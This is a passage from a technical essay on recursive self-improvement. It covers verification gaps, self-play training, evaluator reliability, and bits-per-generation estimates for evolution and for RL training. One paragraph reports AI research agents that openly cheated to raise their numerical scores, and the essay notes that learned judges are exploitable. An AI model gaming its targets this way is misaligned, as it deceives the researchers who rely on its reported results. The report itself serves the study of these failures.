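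Suppose a program accepts only changes that a formal theory T proves to be good, and is considering a successor that will follow the same rule. The program does not know which changes the successor will make, so the natural way to show that they will all be good is to prove that whatever T proves is true. T cannot prove this about itself. The successor could use weaker axioms that T can prove sound, but its own successor would then need weaker ones still. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). It arises when one reasoner has to approve another's future reasoning, so it does not prevent a program from proving that a new sorting routine gives the same results in fewer steps.

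Test performance is easier to determine. A computer can check whether a program solves 900 of 1,000 given problems within a minute each by running it for at most 1,000 minutes and counting the solutions. If the problems are a random sample of the ones that matter, the count also provides an estimate of performance on the rest. If two versions each solve about half of all problems, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between them with reasonable confidence takes about 200 problems per version, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 20,000.

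A test also becomes less reliable as a system reuses it. If the system tries 1,000 equally able variants on the same 200 problems, the top score will be roughly 11 percentage points above their true level through luck alone. Testing on fresh problems would show that the gain isn't real, but a closed system has to generate those problems itself once it has used up its initial stock.

### Judging better than producing

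A language model can act as its own evaluator. It writes several answers, scores them and trains on the ones it scored highest. This can work when the model is better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers. Let f[g] be the same answers after model g has scored them and a filter has given more weight to the ones with high scores. Then

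gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose 40% of its attempts at a question are right, and as a judge it accepts 80% of the right attempts and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 32 right and 24 wrong, so 57% of the accepted answers are right. The gap is the difference between this and the original 40%, or 17 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. A successor trained on the accepted answers improves in accuracy by about the size of the gap, less whatever the training fails to transfer.

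Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap, the gain as a share of the possible improvement, rose steadily with the computing power used in the original training.

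On factual trivia, filtering their own answers improved accuracy by less than 1 point for all four Qwen-2 models, although the largest, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that has not learned a fact gets little help from rereading its own guess, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved 8.8% and filtering added another 17 points, while the three smaller models gained almost nothing. An ordinary program can check a completed sudoku instantly, but the smaller models could not do so reliably, so they did not benefit from the puzzles being easy to check in theory.

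The sudoku gain came without any new data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain gains of this kind as *sharpening*, in which training makes knowledge already in the model easier to use. Sharpening moves the model towards the responses that it rates highest itself. The simplest rating is the probability the model gives a response. The model can calculate this quickly for any one response, but finding its most probable response may take an impractically long search.

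Suppose a model gives the correct response to a question a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% over thousands of wrong responses, each with less than 1%. A single sample is correct 10% of the time, but the most probable of 50 samples is correct 99.5% of the time, because the correct response almost certainly appears among them and has a higher probability than any wrong one. Training on responses selected this way makes the model give the correct response on the first attempt, without adding any new knowledge about the world.

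Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on six tasks with seven models. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses was often more accurate than the usual method of taking the most likely token at each step. They also prove that filtering and retraining works only if the original model gives good responses enough probability. If the correct response has a probability of one in a million, 50 samples will almost never include it. In their theory, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement. If the most probable response is wrong, however, sharpening makes the model give that response more consistently.

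Sharpening also stops eventually, because once a model nearly always gives its top-rated response, the filter has nothing left to select. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, at a similar rate for models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to get a question right in one or a few attempts but less likely to get it right at least once in many attempts, possibly because they had rejected rare correct answers. Part of the first-round gain in the two smaller models came only from putting answers in the required format.

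### Self-play without human data

A model can keep giving the filter new answers to check by writing its own problems as well as solving them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which uses Python as the independent evaluator.

1. The model proposes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. It discards programs that fail, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.
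3. The same model, now as solver, has to work out whichever part of the exercise is missing, which may be the output, the input or the program itself.
4. Python checks the answer by running the code.
5. Training rewards the solver for correct answers. If a share s of its attempts succeed, the proposer receives 1 − s, or nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail.

If the program multiplies two whole numbers greater than one, recovering its input is Mahoney's factoring problem. The proposer does not need to be able to factor, because Python computes the product. It also does not need a proof that the exercise is hard, because the solver's attempts measure the difficulty. The formula gives the highest rewards for exercises that the solver rarely gets right. A success rate of one in eight gives a reward of 0.875, and a rate of one half gives 0.5.

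The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best rival, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. The model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training exercise was about code. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text. The benchmark scores do not distinguish new skills from improvements in existing ones.

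R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no outside check. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) classes it as "ungrounded" self-play, unlike the "grounded" Absolute Zero. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers each one several times, with the most common answer counted as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the attempts give that answer. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model, alongside their repaired version, R-Quest.

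| Model | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.2 |
| R-Zero, round three (its best) | 49.1 |
| R-Zero, round ten | 34.6 |
| R-Quest, round ten (its best) | 51.9 |

R-Zero got worse partly because its questions got worse. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 76.5% of a sample of questions valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. The others lacked a condition, contradicted themselves or were ambiguous. Such questions tend to attract conflicting answers, so they look suitably difficult. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with a middling level of agreement, reduced the valid share further, to 27.6%. To test whether invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained on 1,273 of the questions, 507 of them invalid, and then on the same set with those 507 repaired. The final average was 46.5 with the original set and 49.9 with the repaired one.

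The questions also became repetitive. By the fifth round, three types made up nearly 60% of a sample. R-Zero groups questions with similar wording to penalise repetition, but it split the most common type across 22 groups and so missed most of the repeats.

R-Quest trains the solver beforehand to reject invalid questions, and has a frozen copy of the original model compare each new question with eight others. Its results show that self-play can continue beyond three rounds. But GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the labels for the validity training, and R-Quest reuses some of them in every round. The loop can still count as closed under Mahoney's definition, because the labels were there from the start. But the experiment does not show that a model could learn to recognise its own bad questions without those labels.

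*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reaches a compatible result by separating two parts of self-play: the gate that decides which exercises enter the training set and the reward for solving them. A strict gate kept training stable under every reward tested, including one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without the gate, none of the rewards kept training stable. When the solver was still rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the proposer access to the true answers sped up the collapse, because clean exercises led the solver more quickly to answers that were consistent but wrong.

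Other recent systems rely on something besides a model's votes. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses optimisation software to ground the exercises. PasoDoble draws on pretraining text, and *SPADE* (2026) reports that it keeps improving after R-Zero levels off. Such help does not guarantee continued improvement. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models that learned to use a search tool by answering self-generated questions reached a first peak within about 50 training steps and gained little or nothing after the second iteration.

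### Schaul's three conditions

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) sets out what a closed system needs to master any desired capability. The system's feedback must be informative and agree with what an outside observer wants. Its experience must cover all the situations the observer cares about, and it needs enough memory and computing power. R-Zero lacked good feedback because majority votes rewarded bad questions, and its coverage shrank to a few types of exercise.

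Schaul's closed system has no inputs or outputs, so the observer can watch it but cannot correct it. All feedback has to come from a substitute for the observer inside the system, such as a reward function. Whoever builds the system must get that substitute right in advance, because nothing can correct it once the system is running.

Schaul's example is a program that writes proofs and receives a point whenever the proof checker Lean verifies a new theorem from a list. It also formulates lemmas and stores them for reuse. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. Schaul concedes that most of the difficulty doesn't arise in mathematics, because Lean's feedback is reliable. For language in general, he judged that no existing training method had adequate feedback. Predicting the next word does not match what users want, people's preferences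 come from outside the system, and a model trained to imitate those preferences becomes exploitable. He suggests that a system play many narrow language games, each with its own scoring rule, and judge afterwards which were worth playing.

These conditions are required for success, but they don't show how often a real system can meet them. The claim about "any desired capability" also assumes that the feedback already contains the facts the task depends on.

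### A ranking of evaluators

The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* orders evaluators by how far a system can trust them.

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Covers few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Test suites, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judge | Reward models, language models as judges | Limited by the judge's own ability, and exploitable |
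| Self-assessment | A model's confidence or agreement with itself | Easiest to game |

The survey concludes that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluators are strongest. For example, evolutionary program search, which works at the top two levels, has produced some of the best results. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". The comparison also can't separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the subject, because proof checkers exist only in mathematics and programming, which may suit self-improvement for other reasons.

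Experiments that hold the task fixed are better evidence. The survey describes one in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress. Self-assessment can also favour the mistakes a model is surest of, as rewards tied to confidence did in work by Tan and colleagues that the survey cites.

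A strong evaluator is not sufficient either. The survey reports experiments by Lin in which a model learned to write code under a reward that a program could verify. The model's success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero, so training can fail even when the score is right. A system with a sound evaluator may also make steady progress on a question no longer worth answering. The survey notes that its ranking cannot detect this, because the ranking takes the goal as given.

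### Judging research and raising a score

Choosing which research to pursue is hard for every evaluator in the table, and a system that improves AI has to do it constantly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

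The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the original researchers in 77%. To get that figure, they randomly drew each proposal's score from those given by researchers outside the original discussion. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

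With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, and Fable 5 was the best of many models tested, so its lead over chance may be partly luck. Almost all the models scored too close to chance to be distinguished from it. These included GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

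The human judgements used as the standard are themselves unreliable. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement was only 53%. Discussing their judgements and keeping only the confident ones raised it to 68%, and dropping pairs with similar scores raised it to 77%. TASTE therefore contains the clearer cases. It measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that both the researchers and the models could have done better with more time.

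Models did far better when the goal was a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents public benchmarks for ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and used the results to choose what to try next. They reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the small models' other abilities.

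Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, AI agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods proposed by experienced human researchers. This compares the best ideas from the agents' runs with the average human idea, so part of the agents' advantage comes from having a test that picks out the best of many attempts. The agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they probably did not merely exploit the original tests.

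Other attempts have had more problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which agents worked towards a numerical target. The targets often failed to capture what the researchers wanted to know. Some agents openly cheated to raise their scores, as in Mahoney's example of a chess player that kills its opponent after losing its queen. The researchers found it hard to predict when agents would cheat.

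## How many bits does evolution gain per generation?

Biological evolution has improved organisms for billions of years, with survival and reproduction in a particular environment as its evaluator instead of a proof checker or a benchmark. It is therefore an open process that takes in new information every generation. The fourth premise of the case against RSI is that such a process gains far more bits per step than a closed system. For evolution, "information" means how far selection has narrowed down which genes a population carries.

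Suppose k variants of an organism are equally likely to be the best suited to their environment, and only the best one survives. Learning which one survived gives log₂ k bits. One survivor out of eight gives 3 bits, and discarding half of the variants gives 1 bit. These are maximums, because luck also affects survival. If the better of two variants survives 55% of the time and the other 45%, observing whether one organism survives gives only about 0.007 bits of information about which variant is better.

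The bits a population gains through selection describe its environment. On dark soil, owls catch pale mice more easily, so the colour of the surviving mice reflects the colour of the ground. Their genes come to record which coat colour works there, but not why, and the record goes out of date if the ground changes. Krakauer (2011) proposes in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* that organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them. Selection also requires differences in fitness. Baez (2017) derives a formula in *Information Geometry (Part 16)* in which the square of a population's learning rate equals the variance of its fitness, so the learning rate is zero when all members reproduce equally well.

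### Estimates of about one bit

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 how many deaths it takes for one gene variant to replace another. If the better variant makes up a fraction x of the population and the death rate of the other is higher by s, the extra deaths in one generation are s(1 − x) of the population, and x grows by about s·x(1 − x). Each small increase in x therefore requires extra deaths, as a fraction of the population, equal to 1/x times the increase. As x rises from a starting fraction p to 1, these deaths add up to ln(1/p) times the population. The advantage s cancels out, so weak selection needs as many deaths as strong selection but spreads them over more generations.

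For a variant that starts at a frequency of one in a million, the total number of deaths needed for selection to spread it is about 14 times the population. Allowing for genes that come in pairs, Haldane took 30 times the population as a typical figure. If a species can lose 10% of each generation to this selection, replacing one variant with another takes about 300 generations. The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* relates his argument to breeders' difficulty in selecting for every desired quality at once.

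In 1961, Motoo Kimura converted Haldane's count of the deaths required by selection into bits. A variant that spreads from a fraction p of the population to all of it adds log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1.44 times Haldane's ln(1/p). Kimura estimated that the ancestors of mammals gained about 10^8 bits this way over 500 million years.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. He counts information in observable traits, so a species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if all become blue-eyed. If couples have N offspring on average, his long-term limit for all traits together is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, or 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. He argues that sexual reproduction does not change the limit, though he admits that his mathematics was not rigorous.

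Actual rates should be lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Chance would almost never produce all 40 bits at once, so he divides them into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, about one animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by luck, and its descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population. The whole organ takes about 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

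### How sex changes the estimate

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different figure, using a model that Worden describes and rejects. Each genome has G sites, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is its number of good sites. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. Without sex, offspring are copies of one parent apart from new mutations, so useful changes in separate family lines cannot combine, and the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, each child mixes the sites of two parents, and some children get many more good sites than average. MacKay found that such a population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, counting each good site as a bit.

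If a genome of G = 100 million sites starts at random, an average organism has 50 million good sites, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the survivors average 4,000 more good sites than the whole group did. Their children have the same average, and mixing the parents' genes restores most of the variation for the next round. In ideal conditions, every site would be good after about 25,000 generations, compared with 50 million at a gain of one site per generation.

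But a good site is not the same as a bit of information. The computer engineer Wei Dai showed the difference with a puzzle in the comments on *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Alice must guess the answers on a true-or-false exam, and a friend who has seen the answers can send her one bit. If he sends her the answer to one question, her expected score on 100 questions rises from 50 to 50.5. If he tells her which answer is more common, true or false, and she gives it every time, her expected score rises to about 54. On an exam of 100 million questions, that one bit would add about 4,000 correct answers, the same as the gain in MacKay's first generation.

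Later generations do gain more than a bit each. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures information by how much genomes that evolve under selection differ from those that would evolve without it. If selection fixes one particular DNA base out of the four at each of n positions, it supplies 2n bits. A site that is good in 50.004% of genomes instead of 50% carries almost no information. Applying this measure to MacKay's model with 100 million sites gives roughly these figures.

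| Generations | Good sites gained | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.5 bits |
| 100 | 310,000 | 2,800 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.1 million | 280,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 29 million | 26 million bits |
| 25,000 | 50 million | 100 million bits |

At first the information grows with the square of the number of generations. The gain soon passes one bit per generation and averages about 4,000 bits per generation over the whole period.

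Selection can supply many bits per generation because each individual's survival or death is a separate result. Wei Dai pointed out that specifying which half of a population of N dies takes nearly N bits. Yudkowsky replied that an observer could read that much from a carefully chosen set of survivors, but that not all of it would end up in the population's gene frequencies. Hledík and colleagues later proved a general limit of N × C bits per generation for a population that reproduces asexually, or 2 × N × C bits for one that reproduces sexually with selection acting on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures in bits how unequally organisms reproduce. It equals 1 if half of them leave no offspring and the rest reproduce equally.

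This limit is up to N times higher than the early ones, but a population approaches it only when selection on each site is weak. Suppose one member of an asexual population of 100 carries a useful variant, which has a 1% chance of taking over by luck alone. If only that member reproduces, the variant takes over at once. Selection then supplies log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of information, and the cost of selection is also 6.6 bits. A slight advantage supplies much less information in total but up to 100 bits for each bit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its cost goes into making the variant spread faster rather than making it more likely to take over.

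Hledík and colleagues apply the limit to humans, assuming an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits. This gives a maximum of 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because it adds the effects of separate sites. A cycle of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so he thinks fitness is at least a product of many factors. Multiplication alone makes little difference, since ranking organisms by a product of positive factors gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. Hledík and colleagues also multiply the effects of sites in their simulations. Worden's objection is stronger for organs that are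 useless until every part is in place.

He also argues that in MacKay's model a new 40-bit trait could easily evolve in one generation. This confuses a gain in good sites across the genome with the completion of a particular trait. In a genome of a million random sites, one generation of selection would raise the share of good versions at each of the 40 sites the trait needs from 50% to about 50.04%.

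Nobody knows how close real species come to the higher limit. Yudkowsky thought about one bit per generation fitted the history of life, since we don't see species gaining thousands of bits. Wei Dai replied that species might gain so few because useful mutations are scarce, a shortage that is absent from MacKay's random starting population.

### Keeping the information

A population also has to keep copying errors from erasing the information it has gained. Yudkowsky tried to derive a limit on the size of the useful genome from this. Mammals make about one error per 100 million bases copied, so a genome with 100 million useful bases suffers about one harmful mutation per copy. Each harmful mutation eventually causes one death, even if it is mild, because a mild one spreads to more animals before it kills any. If selection can remove only half of each generation, he reasoned, it cannot protect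 more than about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

Yudkowsky's own simulation contradicted his rule that the amount of information a population can keep grows with the inverse of the mutation rate. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount grew with the inverse square. With 1,000 organisms, 1,000 sites and an error rate of 0.5% per site, about 947 sites stayed good, while the limit under Yudkowsky's rule would be 200. For the mammalian error rate, an inverse-square limit would be 10^16 bases, far more than the 3 billion in the human genome.

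According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, the mistake was to overlook that one death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation causes one death. If the average organism carries M harmful mutations and mates pair at random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √M mutations. Removing the worse half then removes about √M mutations per organism in one generation. This estimate is too favourable to selection because it assumes that the least fit always die. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation, but not the view that some limit exists.

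The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected to counting useful bases as if they were bits that selection had chosen. He imagined a program that grows by random changes, while its author can correct only K bits. Everything in the finished program might have a function, even though the author chose only K bits of it. Yudkowsky agreed that a gene can be copied and then altered, so that useful DNA grows faster than the information selection supplies, but he maintained that every useful base still needs protection from errors.

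Hledík and colleagues could not find a general limit on how much information a population can maintain. For a site under strong selection, they calculate that one bit of cost per generation maintains about 0.69/μ bits, where μ is the error rate. At Yudkowsky's rate of one in 100 million, that is 69 million bits, close to his figure. Under weak selection with sex, one bit of cost maintains about N/μ bits, where N is the population size. At the same error rate, that is a trillion bits for a population of 10,000.

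In a simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites each, a site held only 0.088 bits, because selection barely shifted the odds between its two versions. Holding 88 bits across all the sites required 0.0012 bits per generation. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, likewise concludes that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution, but that using it requires genetic codes spread over many sites, so a design that depends on a few exact bases cannot benefit much.

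### Chaitin's evolving programs

*To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) models evolution as a random walk among computer programs. The organism is a single program that prints a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is also a program, which reads the organism and outputs a changed version. The new version replaces the old one if it is fitter. A mutation n bits long occurs with probability 2^−n, so a short mutation is likely even if it changes the whole organism.

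Chaitin measures progress by how soon the organism matches the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print. Matching that number takes about N bits of information that no computation can supply. In his proof, the organism stores an estimate of Ω, the probability that a random program eventually stops.

1. The organism starts with an estimate of zero and prints a number that grows as the estimate approaches Ω from below.
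2. A mutation raises the estimate by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or some smaller power of one half.
3. If the new estimate is still below Ω, the mutant prints a larger number and replaces its parent.
4. If the new estimate is above Ω, the mutant runs forever. An oracle for the halting problem reports this, and the parent stays.

If the mutations occur in order of size, each answer from the oracle determines one more binary digit of Ω, halving the range in which Ω can lie. Chaitin compares this directed order with two kinds of random search. The table omits constant factors and, for cumulative evolution, a logarithmic factor.

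| Kind of search | Mutations needed for N bits | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | 2^N | 1 million | 10^30 |
| Random mutations that build on earlier ones | N² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Mutations in the best order | N | 20 | 100 |

Cumulative evolution takes on the order of N² mutations because the mutation that adjusts the kth digit occurs roughly once in k attempts. Waiting for each of these mutations in turn takes about 1 + 2 + … + N attempts, or N²/2. Chaitin did not prove that random evolution must be slower than directed design.

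No computer could run this model, because no program can do what the oracle does. Chaitin uses the oracle once to compare organisms and again to discard mutations that never finish, and he considers the second use questionable. The oracle also supplies all the new information, at one bit per answer. On a sealed computer with pseudorandom mutations, the logarithmic bound would apply instead. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) similarly argues that genetic programming, which evolves programs inside a computer, cannot produce a program more complex than the system that evolves it when the randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator.

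Later work has made the model somewhat more realistic. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports a version by Abrahão in which programs have limited running time and still gain n bits in about n²(log n)² mutations. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) is a first test of Chaitin's idea of mutation on artificial and biological examples. But real DNA copying errors are not arbitrary programs, and *Turing Machines and Evolution. A Critique of Gregory Chaitin’s Metabiology* (2017) concludes that the theory oversimplifies biology and fails as a model of natural selection. The model does show how much faster a search becomes when it can keep partial successes.

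### A million steps

At one bit per generation, evolution gains a million bits in a million generations. Mahoney's bound allows a closed system only about 20 bits in a million rewrites, plus a few to mark where the number ends. This ratio of about 50,000 to 1 is a large part of what makes the claim that RSI is impractical persuasive. The comparison is an inference from his bound; his 2008 messages exclude evolution from RSI but do not compare the speeds of the two.

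The two figures also measure different things. The million bits are information about an environment, while the 20 bits are algorithmic complexity. Evolution gains algorithmic complexity even without selection. Copying 3 billion bases at the mammalian error rate produces about 30 errors, and recording where and what they are takes nearly 900 bits, almost all of which are noise. The closed system gains no information about an environment.

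Counting steps also ignores how long each one takes. At 25 years per human generation, a million generations take 25 million years, while a program that rewrites itself once a second completes a million rewrites in 12 days. Greater speed cannot close the gap in bits, since the same program would gain only about 50 bits in 25 million years. But speed can greatly increase ability, because a faster program does more computing in the same time, as AlphaZero's rapid rise at chess showed.

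Evolution and self-improving programs also have different starting points. A one-gigabyte program can hold up to 8 billion bits before its first rewrite. At one bit per generation, selection would need 8 billion generations to supply that many. A trained language model starts with the results of an enormous amount of computation as well.

Most proposals for RSI are not closed. A system that ran one yes-or-no experiment per step could gain up to one bit per step, as much as the classic estimate for evolution. If it read a megabyte of new measurements per step, it could gain up to 8 million bits. The large ratio therefore reflects the difference between open and closed processes, and is no reason to expect a machine that can run experiments to learn more slowly than a species.

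### Learning within a lifetime

By Mahoney's own figures, human learning is an open process that is much faster than selection. He thought a person could learn 10^9 bits, which is about one bit per second over 30 years. At one bit per generation, selection takes 25 years to gain each bit. Even at the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues allow in theory, selection would be more than a million times slower than one person learning.

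The comparison of totals is less certain than the comparison of rates. Mahoney's figure of 10^7 bits for the genes behind the brain matches Worden's maximum for the design of an animal brain. But Worden's figure rests on an assumption he made for illustration, that the brain gained a tenth of a bit per generation for 100 million generations. The human genome can hold 6 billion bits. If most of them carried useful information, a person's genes would hold several times as much as the person ever learns.

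Krakauer argues that learning evolved as a way around the limit on how fast the genome can gain information from the environment. What an animal learns is usually lost when it dies, but people pass on much of what they learn through speech and writing. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticises both Worden and MacKay for leaving this cultural inheritance out of their limits.

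## How many bits does machine training gain, and at what cost?

Language models first learn from human writing. In this stage, called pre-training, a model reads trillions of tokens and predicts each one before seeing it. Later it usually goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and learns from a score. Evolution strategies, a less common alternative, make random changes to a model's weights and move the weights towards the changes that score well. Here, "information" means the part of the feedback that the learner could not already predict, and "cost" means the computing needed to obtain that feedback.

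### A verdict is worth at most one bit

If a model gives the next token a probability p, seeing that token conveys −log₂ p bits. An attempt at a task with a pass-or-fail reward conveys, on average, no more than

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where p is the pass rate. This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At a pass rate of 50%, H(p) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, or 1 bit. At 1%, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. *STRIDE* (2026) gives the general rule, which is that a reward cannot carry more information about the correct reasoning steps than its own entropy.

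H(p) averages the information from successes and failures. At a pass rate of 1%, a success conveys 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.0145. A hundred attempts therefore yield about 8 bits, most of them from a single success.

The table compares a verdict with being shown the answer, for a question that has one right answer.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a verdict |
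|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

On average, a learner gains at least as much information from the right answer as from a verdict on a guess, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. This holds even when p is above 50%, where −log₂ p falls below H(p), because −log₂ p is then the surprise in the likeliest case, while H(p) averages over all cases.

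*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay defending reinforcement learning, accepts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that pre-training must first bring the pass rate up to a reasonable level. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computing, a model going from 1 in 100,000 to 100% spends three-fifths of its computing below 1%, where each attempt yields at most 0.08 bits. Self-play avoids this problem because an opponent of equal strength keeps the pass rate near 50%.

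Common training methods lose some of even this small amount. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that learning stalls when all the attempts in a group get the same score. With 16 attempts and a pass rate of 1%, that happens in 85% of groups.

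### Testing the limit with very small adapters

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* used this limit to predict how small a change reinforcement learning needs to make to a model. GRPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, whose update after each attempt is a product, G = S × A. S is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. A, the advantage, says how much better than expected the attempt scored. S depends only on the model and its own output, so it carries no information about the unknown reward function R. By the data-processing inequality,

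I(G;R) ≤ H(A),

given the training so far. If the advantage can take only B different values, each attempt supplies at most log₂ B bits, however large the model and however long the attempt. In supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce a given text, the possible information grows with the number of tokens.

The company, which develops tools for training models, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines how many weights it has. The smallest ordinary adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has rank 1 and about 3 million weights. Training on the MATH benchmark used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the verdicts could supply at most 320,000 bits. The company predicted that a rank-1 adapter would be large enough, and the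 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

The result is consistent with the argument but does not measure how much the model learned. At 2 bits per weight, a typical storage figure, the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the most the verdicts could supply.

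Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used far smaller adapters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. The adapters combined fixed random matrices using a few trained numbers shared across the model's layers. With 13 such numbers, or 208 bits, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 numbers it reached 95%. Supervised training with adapters of the same two sizes reached only 83% and 84%.

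The GSM8K run produced about 90,000 verdicts (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes). These could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the change to the model fit in 208 bits (26 bytes). Anyone with the original model and the fixed matrices could rebuild the improved model from those bits.

Some of this gain may come from the format of the answers. In a separate comparison by Morris and colleagues, which took its baseline from another project, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. That comparison also includes harder tests, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 with all 7.6 billion weights trained. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Small models and Llama models needed larger adapters, and all the tests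 were in mathematics.

### Counting what a model stores

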